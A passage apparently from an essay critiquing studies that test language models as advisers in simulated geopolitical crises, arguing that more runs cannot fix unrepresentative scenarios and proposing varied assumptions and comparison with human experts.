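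More runs do not solve this. With 380,000 responses, Jensen and colleagues can measure small differences between models precisely, but if a real crisis differs from their questions in some important way, another million responses would have the same fault. Changing one assumption at a time would help more. Researchers could run Two Moonshots without the Chinese programme, let the simulated accidents in Payne's work calm a crisis as well as inflame it, or invite Chinese officials to play China. Jensen and colleagues suggest putting their scenarios to human experts, which would at least show whether the models are more dangerous advisers than the people who do the job now.
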